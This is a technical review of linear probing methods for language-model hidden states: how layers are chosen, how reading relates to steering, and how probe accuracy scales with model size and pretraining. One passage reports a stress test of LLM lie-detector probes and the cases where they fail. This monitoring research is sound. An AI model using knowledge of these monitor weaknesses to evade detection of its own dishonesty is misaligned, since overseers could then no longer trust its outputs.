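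The layer with the best validation score can vary with how the data is split. *Nested cross-validation* checks for this by choosing a layer on part of the training data and scoring it on examples not used in the choice. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies it with 50 different splits. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, and the layers next to layer 30 were statistically indistinguishable from it. The study recorded only layers 29 to 36, and since layer 29 was chosen so often, the best layer may well be lower.

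The inflation from reporting a profile's peak can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the peak with the accuracy at a layer selected on other folds and finds an average difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Selecting on other folds is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work. It gives an uninflated score for the selection procedure, but it doesn't make the selected layer any more meaningful.

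Poulis and colleagues' results show how the Earliest Informative Layer rule can go wrong. If the probes were trained on simple statements about cities, the rule would choose about layer 4, where the probe gets negated statements backwards. Ties make this more likely, because when probes score perfectly at many layers, a rule that prefers early layers picks the first. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* when they took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B. The rule chose a middle layer for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two of them.

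One of those two probes was trained on the same facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The other was trained on the answers "Yes" and "No" to a single question about deception. In both cases the training classes differ in wording, and an early layer can probably represent that difference well. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layers for these probes by how well the probes scored on a separate role-play dataset, which led them to layers 22 and 36.

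Moving to a later layer did not solve the problem. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the training examples mattered much more than the layer. One test placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a persona, such as a flat-earther. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored an AUROC of 0.438. In another test, a user asked for a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer left out the brackets while the wrong one included them. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, so they seem to have been tracking whether an answer followed the instruction. A new probe, whose training examples included instructions to answer incorrectly, scored 1.000 on the brackets test and 0.976 on the persona test with the same rule for choosing layers.

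Using a fixed relative depth avoids the risk of selecting a lucky layer, but concepts emerge at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth of a statement about one city was almost perfectly readable by layer 12, while the AUROC for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" was still about 0.65 and rising. Counting how many of five cities are in Germany also needed later layers. Comparing these concepts at a relative depth of 0.38 would reflect when each one emerges more than how readable it becomes.

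Bürger and colleagues found that representing truth requires two dimensions, also at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues measured those dimensions across layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later middle layers the general direction explained the larger share. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a transition partway through the network.

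Combining all layers usually gives the highest score. In the study of tool use, a probe on all layers' activations combined beat the better of the middle and last layers by 0.024 to 0.033 in all six models. The study did not compare it with the best single layer, so the gain over that layer may be smaller. The combined probe also has dozens of times as many weights as a single-layer probe, and the number grows with model depth, so Wu and Wei tested one-layer and all-layer probes separately across model sizes.

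There is another way to use all the layers, which is to look for disagreement between them. For each of Alice's easy questions, Mallen and colleagues listed the scores of the probes at every layer. They then measured how unusual a new list x was:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

Here μ is the average list and Σ describes how the scores normally vary together. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's prompts in training. It can indicate that the usual relation between layers no longer holds, but it can't identify the correct answer.

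The most sensible way to get a robust estimate is to choose the layer on examples that differ from the training set. An experimenter could train on affirmative statements, choose the layer on negated ones, and report the score on a third construction. The prompt should vary too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. Experimenters should use the same procedure for every model they compare, and report the scores for all layers alongside the chosen one.

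Choosing a layer takes more labelled examples, and sometimes no good layer exists. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82.

### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark avoided choosing a layer by probe score. Their copying of activations between prompts had picked out a group of positions and layers that affected the model's verdict, and they probed the deepest layer in that group, layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They then tested each probe's direction by adding it to the activations of false statements throughout the group:

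effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE" as the model's next word. If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for altered false ones, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

In the 13B model, adding negated statements to the training data raised the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 77% to 85% and the effect of the logistic regression direction from 13% to 33%.

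However, a more accurate probe doesn't always have a larger effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to probe training data made up of "larger than" statements about numbers improved accuracy on statements about Spanish words. But in the 13B model, it cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 71% to 26%. Marks and Tegmark also tried the direction that separates likely from unlikely text. It predicted truth poorly on many datasets, yet had an effect of 70%, possibly because truth and probability are closely correlated for these Spanish statements. An intervention can therefore show that a direction affects the output without showing that it represents truth.

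Tiwari and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they removed features that a truth probe shared with the model it read, Gemma-2-9B. The share of answers that flipped rose to 27% when they removed 54 features. When they removed 16, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, and accuracy did not improve. The features affect the answer, but removing them mostly pushes the model towards saying "False".

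Mallen and colleagues compared interventions across layers. They reflected each activation h to the other side of the average activation μ:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

With w scaled to length 1, the reflection moves an activation from 3 units above the average along the probe's direction to 3 units below it. Difference-in-means directions again changed the output far more than those from logistic regression. But their effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the same probes transferred best from Alice to Bob, so the layers with the most robust probes were not those with the largest causal effects. Mallen and colleagues caution that a reflection may push activations outside their normal range and that the resulting errors may compound in later layers.

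### Reading and steering

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe scores highest. Wang, Dang and colleagues tested this practice in three models. They trained emotion probes on sound and images and tested them on text. They then steered one layer at a time and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the model's writing. They scaled the added direction to the length of the activations at each layer, which is also important when comparing checkpoints.

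| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading (relative depth) | Best layer for steering (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

Layers here count from 0, and relative depth is the layer divided by the highest layer number.

The paper's headline figure is that steering elsewhere is 26 times stronger than at the best layer for reading, but this compares four layers with one. When single layers were compared in Qwen, steering towards joy raised joy's rated probability by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, about a sevenfold difference. With only 30 prompts, both 95% intervals include zero. A larger sweep over all 28 layers supports the overall pattern. The effects were strongest at layer 18 for joy, layer 17 for anger and layer 20 for sadness,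 and there was almost no effect at either end of the model.

Most of the gap in Qwen comes from choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy when the accuracy curve is nearly flat. The probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best. A rule like Earliest Informative Layer would have picked a good steering layer.

Wang, Dang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer is consistently at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 across architectures. They tested only three models, which is few for such a claim, and one of them, MiniCPM, adds little support. Steering four of its layers together towards joy raised the probability by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the location of its best layer may be noise.

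They also propose a formula for the effect of steering at layer L:

effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

The formula is based on the plausible idea that the concept must already be readable and enough layers must remain to act on it. But θ and τ were chosen separately for each model to match the location of a single peak, so it is only weak evidence that the formula matched layer 20 exactly in Qwen and was off by one layer in Phi-4. In MiniCPM, it was still off by nine layers.

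The results in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* don't fit the proposed range. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards particular next words worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26 and had almost no effect in the middle layer. Steering at the layer with the best logit-lens score, excluding the last layer, achieved more than 99% of the largest possible effect for all five concept families. Always steering at layer 24 achieved at least 79%. These results may differ from the emotion study's because producing a particular word, unlike changing the tone of a passage, is a task for the end of the network.

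The same paper reports that trained probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, and presents this as proof that probe accuracy is useless for choosing where to steer. This evidence is weak because class imbalance could explain the high accuracy. In one family, steering aimed at the answer "November", which was correct for only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe had the same task, it could have reached 97.7% accuracy by always answering "not November". An AUROC would show whether the concept was readable in the early layers.

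Other studies find the mismatch without this problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations over the objects affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately, but changing the activations had no effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a more awkward case in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A full linear probe scored near its maximum at every layer, while interventions had by far their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction used for the intervention was perfect at layer 5, but it also did well from layer 0 to layer 15.

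A model may still use a concept even if intervening on it at one layer fails. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a layer chosen by probe accuracy shifted the activations, but the shift faded after a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the shift through to the output. Later layers had apparently corrected the change when it was made at only one layer.

Anyone who needs both a reading layer and a steering layer should therefore choose them separately, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. For weak supervision, though, poor steering is not a good reason to discard a readable layer, because training may still lead the student to use what that layer represents.

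## Comparing models of different sizes

Experimenters can plot probe scores against model size if they choose every model's layer by the same procedure. The most thorough such study is by Wu and Wei, who probed 20 base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training. The models come from five families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. One of the six tasks was telling true statements from false ones, one was spotting agreement with a user's false claim, and the other four concerned harmful or policy-breaking text. For every task and model, they trained probes on ten training set sizes, from 32 to one million labels, and tested them on 36,000 examples.

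The comparison uses two probes. The *one-layer probe* is an ordinary linear probe on the last token's activation. The *all-layer probe* reads every layer at every token, gives each token a linear score, smooths those scores and keeps the highest. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the one-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. Only the one-layer probe strictly measures linear accessibility, because taking a maximum isn't linear. But the main results use the all-layer probe, and the one-layer results are easiest to understand as a variation on them.

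### The size law

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth (1 − AUROC) falls from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model. If we plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of parameters, the seven points lie close to a straight line:

log E = log A − α log N

Undoing the logarithms gives the size law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

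Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at 1 billion, and α is the steepness of the line. For Qwen2.5, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−α) = 0.86 at any starting size. The error therefore falls slowly, and halving it requires a model about 25 times larger.

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) also found a straight line like this for linear classifiers on image models of increasing scale, provided the models had the same kind of training data.

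The other four families follow the same law with different constants:

| Family | Models on the line | Error multiplied per doubling, all-layer probe | Same, one-layer probe | Error at 8B, all-layer probe | Labels to get half-way at 8B, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, from about 5B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.072 | 440 |
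| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.086 | 510 |

The errors at 8B come from the fitted lines. "Half-way" means midway between chance error and the probe's error with plenty of labels.

Some of these differences may be noise. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. With two sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so depending on the pair, doubling the model appeared to do anything from raising the error by 6% to cutting it by a third. With three sizes, α was always positive, between 0.10 and 0.28. It settled to between 0.17 and 0.25 with four sizes, once the largest was about ten times the smallest. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range that equally short runs of Qwen2.5 produce, so there is no good evidence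 that those families improve more slowly. The steeper slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are outside that range.

A comparison of two models therefore can't establish a size trend, even within one family and with a million labels.

### How many labels a probe needs

Few probing studies have a million labels. With very few, every probe is close to chance. As labels are added, the error falls towards the floor that the size law predicts, and it gets there sooner in larger models. The label law combines these observations:

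E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and 0.5 is the error at chance. The final fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that remains. It equals 1 with no labels, falls to one half when D = B/√N, and approaches 0 as D grows. For truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

Suppose we compare a 7B model with a 72B model using 1,000 labels:

| | 7B | 72B |
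|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Share of the distance still to cover | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Predicted error at 1,000 labels | 0.324 | 0.185 |

The gap in error between the 7B and 72B models is 0.139 at 1,000 labels and 0.039 at the floor. If the 7B model's probe had covered the same fraction of the distance to its floor as the 72B model's, its error would be 0.213. So about 80% of the gap at 1,000 labels reflects how many labels the probe needs, and the other 20% reflects how well it could distinguish true from false statements with enough labels.

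The measured gap between the 7B and 72B models is probably even wider. The label law can be off by as much as 0.115 for an individual Qwen2.5 model, partly because B/√N fits some sizes poorly. With half-way points fitted to each model separately, the error at 1,000 labels would be about 0.37 for the 7B model and 0.14 for the 72B model. This is consistent with the measured curves, in which the 7B model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and the 72B model needed about 790.

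The √N is also a rough compromise. Wu and Wei took it from Qwen2.5, where the half-way point fell with model size at an exponent of 0.51. When they fitted a separate exponent to each family, the values ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5.

According to the label law, the probe needs about 50,000 labels to get within 0.01 of the floor at 7B, and about 17,000 at 72B. Experimenters with fewer labels can at least retrain each probe on half of them. If halving the labels greatly increases the small model's error but not the large model's, the comparison understates what the small model represents.

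The number of labels a probe needs may be worth measuring separately, because a student in a weak-supervision experiment also learns from a limited number of examples. A concept that a probe can learn from 200 labels is arguably more salient than one that takes 8,000, even if the floors are equal. A single score from a probe trained on a million labels would not show this difference.

### One layer compared with all layers

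For the one-layer probe, Wu and Wei recorded activations at relative depths of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, with eight depths for Gemma-4. They rescaled the entries using the training examples, tried eight strengths of the L2 penalty, and selected the depth and penalty separately for each of three random draws of the training data. Every model therefore had the same chance to find a good layer, whatever its number of layers. A separate experiment with 100,000 labels read every layer of the Qwen2.5 models:

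| Model | Layers | Entries per activation | Best layer | Error saved over the last layer | Half-way labels, one-layer | Half-way labels, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 16 | 0.084 | 1,788 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 18 | 0.085 | 395 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 27 | 0.056 | 127 | 975 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 19 | 0.049 | 99 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 31 | 0.022 | 65 | 846 |
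| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 45 | 0.025 | 63 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 0.018 | 15 | 243 |

The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and the error rose again in later layers. The best layer came later than in most of the truth profiles from smaller studies, perhaps because the probe read a chat-template token after the statement instead of the statement's full stop.

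The drop in probe performance from the best layer to the last is 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest. Probing only the last layer would therefore add 0.066 to the measured difference between them. Any trend with model size in Burns and colleagues' last-layer measure of salience could partly reflect this larger drop in small models.

The one-layer probe's error also follows a power law in model size, but the label law needs an extra constant, g:

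E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

For truth in Qwen2.5, g = 0.61 and B is about 300. Because g is below 1, the error falls more gradually. On the 7B model, the one-layer probe gets half-way to its error floor with 99 labels but needs roughly 40,000 to come within 0.01 of it. With 1,000 labels, it covers about 41% of the distance on the 0.5B model, 80% on the 7B model and 93% on the 72B model. The shortage of labels therefore matters less for the one-layer probe than for the all-layer probe, except in the smallest models.

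The one-layer probe is also better when there are few labels. With 32 labels, its AUROC on the 72B model is 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe overtakes it at about 10,000 labels in the three largest models and about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. Using the laws fitted to models up to 14B, Wu and Wei predicted that this would happen at 9,300 labels for the 32B model, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across all the tasks and families, choosing a probe this way gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for always switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels.

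With a million labels, the all-layer probe beats the one-layer probe by 0.08 in the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. So the one-layer probe improves more with size partly because the evidence about truth, which is scattered across layers and tokens in small models, is concentrated in one place in large ones. An experiment with the last 64 tokens also supports this. With 10,000 labels, a probe that learned a weight for each token beat the last-token probe by 0.046 in the 1.5B model and by 0.025 in the 32B model.

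Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same layer and token made almost no difference. Across 13 models, the average change in AUROC was between −0.004 and −0.001, depending on the size of the network. The error that remains in small models is therefore probably due to information about truth being elsewhere in the model or missing, rather than being encoded at that layer and token in a form too complicated for a linear probe.

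### Why steady gains can look like saturation

AUROC can't exceed 1, so a model that keeps removing the same share of its error gains less and less AUROC. The size law for Qwen2.5 gives these values:

| Size | Probe error | AUROC | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.150 | 0.850 | |
| 4B | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| 16B | 0.082 | 0.918 | 0.029 |
| 64B | 0.060 | 0.940 | 0.021 |

Each fourfold increase in size removes 26% of the error. On a graph of AUROC, the same results level off towards a ceiling, so a reader might conclude that further increases in size hardly matter.

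Which concept seems to benefit most from a larger model can depend on how improvement is measured. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. From LLaMA-2-7B to the 70B model, R² rose from 0.881 to 0.911 for places around the world and from 0.219 to 0.359 for places in New York City. R² rose more for New York, but the unexplained share fell by a larger percentage for the world, by 25% (from 0.119 to 0.089) compared with 18% for New York (from 0.781 to 0.641).

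Plotting the error on a log scale has a weakness of its own, which is that wrong labels set a lower limit on the error. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, then

measured error = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error

Noisy labels make the size trend look flatter than it is, especially for the best models. If 2% of labels are wrong, a true error that halves from 0.04 to 0.02 appears to fall from 0.058 to 0.039, which is only a third. In Wu and Wei's study, the trends were flattest on policy violations, where the labels came from a mixture of human votes, lists of categories and language models. On that task, doubling the size of a Gemma-4 model removed only about 3% of the error. For truth in Qwen2.5, there is little sign that the error levels off above zero, because when the fitted formula included a lower limit, the best estimate of that limit was zero.

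### Grammar, truth and thresholds

Li and Kim studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including some much smaller than Wu and Wei's. They trained difference-in-means probes on grammatical and ungrammatical examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the probes on 67 sets of minimal pairs, with each set targeting a particular grammatical contrast. The probes succeeded on 9 sets (13.4%) in Pythia-14M and 63 sets (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B.

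A probe succeeds if it beats shuffled labels significantly and by at least five percentage points. Suppose its lead were 3, 4, 6 and 7 points in four models of increasing size. The lead grows steadily, but the result changes from failure to success between the second and third models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale becomes a sudden jump when a benchmark records only whether the score passes a threshold.

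Averaging over 67 sets smooths out the jumps, but the success rate still doesn't measure how readable grammaticality is. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes on English had an average accuracy of only about 67%. None of those five has more than 8 billion parameters, although the study included models with 12, 13 and 14 billion. In a second experiment, which trained and tested probes on 40 of the sets, parameter count accounted for 59.0% of the variance in success rates between models at the final punctuation mark and 51.5% at the word that decides grammaticality. Training data and other differences between model families are left to explain much of the variance.

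Li and Kim probed only the final layer and did not tune this choice. In Qwen2.5, smaller models lose more readability for truth in their last layers than larger ones do. If the same holds for grammar, the trend with size is exaggerated. Difference-in-means probes may exaggerate it further, as they did in Marks and Tegmark's tests of truth.

One of Li and Kim's comparisons does suggest that readability itself improves with size. They measured how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence of a pair higher, and how often the model gave that sentence a higher probability. In small models the probe did worse, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In larger models the gap shrank and then reversed, with the probe ahead by as much as 6.9 points. So the probe improved more with size than the models' own preference for grammatical sentences did.

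Marks and Tegmark argued earlier that linear representations of truth emerge as models get larger. Part of their evidence came from plotting activations along the two directions in which they vary most. For statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, LLaMA-2-7B's activations clustered by superficial features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

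Truth can be read from smaller models, so "emerge" is too strong a word if it implies otherwise. On much more obscure facts, the all-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, and the one-layer probe about 0.74. The plots show whether truth is among the most prominent features of the activations, and whether it has the same direction for different kinds of statement. Those properties may matter more for salience than probe accuracy does, but the evidence here comes from three models in one family.

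Some thresholds may be real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the debate. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a tipping point after replacing accuracy on multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. A continuous score removes one source of artificial jumps, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

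### Concepts with little or no trend

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes what may be a real threshold in the Pythia family. The probe's task was to identify which of several items in a prompt was paired with a given item. Its accuracy was at or barely above chance in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 in all the models with at least 1 billion. Among these larger models, size made little difference. However, the probe read a fixed middle layer, and accuracy might have continued to rise with size at a later layer.

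Even for places around the world, the trend depends on the measure. Gurnee and Tegmark also calculated a *proximity error*, which is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is. It was 0.071 in the 7B model, 0.068 in the 13B model and 0.071 in the 70B model. R² therefore improved steadily with size, while proximity error was no better at 70B than at 7B. One possible reason is that the larger models mainly corrected a few very large mistakes, which strongly affect R² because it squares the errors.

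*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used *sparse probes*, which can read only a few neurons, or entries inside a feed-forward step. On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron and others split into more specific features, but many stayed the same or appeared only at some sizes, in no clear order.

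That study measured how concentrated a feature is, but an ordinary linear probe can perfectly read a feature spread over 500 neurons. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that a trend found for truth holds for every concept. Wu and Wei found lower error in larger models for all six tasks in all five families, but the exponent for the all-layer probe ranged from 0.04 to 0.63.

### What else changes with size

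**Width.** Activations in Qwen2.5 grow from 896 entries to 8,192 as the models get larger, which gives the probe more weights. If the extra weights mainly helped the probe memorize, it should need more labels on larger models, but it needs fewer. Width could still drive the trend, since a wider activation has room for more separate features. When Wu and Wei predicted the truth error of models left out of the fit, width was a slightly better predictor than parameter count, and over all six tasks the two were about equal. The 14B and 32B models have equally wide activations, and their half-way points for the one-layer probe are almost identical (65 and 63 labels), as we would expect if width determined how many labels the probe needs, though this is only one pair of models.

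A partial control is to give every probe the same number of inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark did this by keeping only a fixed number of *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. But this also changes what the probe measures, because a concept that is readable from the full activations but accounts for little of their variance may be lost with the discarded directions.

Larger models usually have more layers, which gives the experimenter more chances to find a layer that does well by luck and gives an all-layer probe more activations to read. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with equal depth, such as the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, which both have 28 layers. Over the six tasks, the larger model's error was on average 30% lower with the all-layer probe, exactly what the size law predicts from the parameter counts. With the one-layer probe it was about 40%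 lower, also close to the prediction. The improvement therefore doesn't require extra layers. The larger model in each pair is also wider, so these pairs can't separate the effects of width and parameter count.

**Training data.** Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes could read places and dates much more accurately from LLaMA-2 models than from Pythia models. Their largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters, almost as many as the smallest LLaMA-2 model. They suspect the gap comes from the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for LLaMA-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. Within a family trained on the same number of tokens, larger models still use more pretraining compute, so separating the effects of size and compute requires comparing checkpoints saved during training.

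**Factual knowledge.** Part of the size trend for truth may show only that larger models know more facts. The task about agreement with false claims seems to control for this, because it uses only facts for which a chat version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. The error on this task still fell by 25% with each doubling of model size, which is faster than for truth.

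However, only 12.5% of the fact pairs passed this filter. A model that answered "yes" 85% of the time, regardless of the statement, would pass about 13% of pairs (0.85 × 0.15). The model may therefore have guessed many of the selected facts correctly by luck. A better filter would test each fact with several wordings and keep only the facts that every model in the comparison answers correctly.

By the fitted lines, a 9B Qwen3.5 model has a truth error of about 0.055, slightly lower than the 0.058 of a model eight times its size from the older Qwen2.5 family. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) probes several families because models of similar size can behave differently if their architecture or training differs. A graph that mixes small old models with large new ones may show a steep trend that has little to do with size. It is safer to fit a line within each family and then compare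 the slopes.

At 100,000 labels, the chat versions of the seven Qwen2.5 models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of their base versions. At the rate the one-layer probe's error falls with model size, the same reduction would take about 0.7 to 2.7 doublings. Some of this advantage may come from the chat template around each statement, which is more familiar to chat models. The difference between a small base model and a large chat model therefore can't be attributed to size alone.

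A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Its truth error with the one-layer probe was 0.044, which on the Qwen3.5 line corresponds to an ordinary model with about 13 billion parameters. Plotting it at either 35 billion or 3 billion would therefore put it off the line.

### How far the trend has been measured

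The largest model in Wu and Wei's fits is Qwen2.5-72B. Marks and Tegmark studied models up to LLaMA-2-70B, as did Gurnee and Tegmark, and Li and Kim studied models up to 14 billion parameters.

Within this range, the size law extrapolates fairly well. When fitted to a family's smaller models, it predicted the error of the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is a wide margin when the error is only 0.06. The typical prediction was off by 19%, compared with 26% when assuming that the next model would be no better than the last. The law's advantage is clearer over larger jumps in size. Using only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no improvement over the 3B model.

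Extrapolating the Qwen2.5 trend to a trillion parameters gives a truth error of about 0.033. But that is 14 times the size of the largest model used to fit the trend, and label mistakes that are too rare to matter at 72 billion parameters could account for a substantial part of an error this small.

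## Comparing checkpoints of one model during pretraining

Checkpoints from one pretraining run differ in training length but not in size, so wider activations or more layers to choose from can't explain a rise in a probe's score. Finished models often differ in size, compute and training text all at once.

The Pythia models have public checkpoints, so experimenters can vary size and training length independently. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that all sizes share a schedule of 143,000 steps with about 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 32,000 corresponds to 67 billion tokens at every size. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sizes also processed the same text in the same order. The 1B model needs some care because it has 16 layers, while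 the next smaller and next larger models have 24.

### An early rise, then fluctuation

In an early study of this kind, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe on the last token at every layer of 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. They trained 11,520 probes for each of five datasets. The datasets covered truth, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes, and whether someone had changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence from a film review.

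Accuracy rose over the first checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of pretraining. It was higher in the middle layers, around layer 18, than in early or late ones. Some of the datasets are less clean than minimal pairs. For the film reviews, Qian and colleagues split the sentences at random, so an original and its altered copy could end up on opposite sides of the split.

They also estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on the label and on the first layer's activations. Dependence on the label kept growing, while dependence on the first layer grew briefly and then shrank. They call these phases fitting and compression. The estimate is indirect because they used a substitute for mutual information, since mutual information itself is very hard to calculate for vectors with thousands of entries.

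Directions found midway through pretraining remained useful. Adding a truth direction from the halfway checkpoint to the activations of Amber's chat version raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68. A direction taken from the chat version itself raised it to 0.66.

### Which concepts become readable first

Reblitz-Richardson examined the early rise in more detail, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. By that step the model had processed about 76 billion tokens, roughly 3.5% of its eventual total. The probes take the mean over all tokens as input. The *onset* of a concept is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%.

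| Concept | What differs within a pair | Word-count baseline | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Compositional moral judgement | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

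Reblitz-Richardson points out that the onsets follow the word-count baseline exactly. For the first two concepts, the 70% threshold is below that baseline. An onset at step 1,000 therefore shows that the activations separate the two sets of words, which needn't involve a concept of morality.

The order of the last two concepts is uncertain. Two random splits of the compositional pairs gave an onset of 4,000 steps and two gave 7,000, and the syntax result comes from a single split.

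Reblitz-Richardson's transfer test, which tests the probe on a kind of moral sentence missing from its training data, gives better evidence about when compositional judgement appears. The probe's accuracy was 55% before pretraining, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. It then hardly changed, reaching 83% at step 36,000. The finished model, trained on about 29 times as many tokens as that checkpoint, scored only about two points higher. The probe passed 70% on this test at step 3,000, earlier than the onset in the table, so an onset is only meaningful alongside the test and threshold that define it.

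### Fragility

The accuracy of the probe for single moral words was 94.2% at step 4,000 and 95.3% at step 36,000. To find out whether the representation was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson measured its *fragility*, meaning how much noise the probe tolerates before it fails. The *critical noise* of a layer is

σ* = min {σ : A(x + ε) < 0.6}, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

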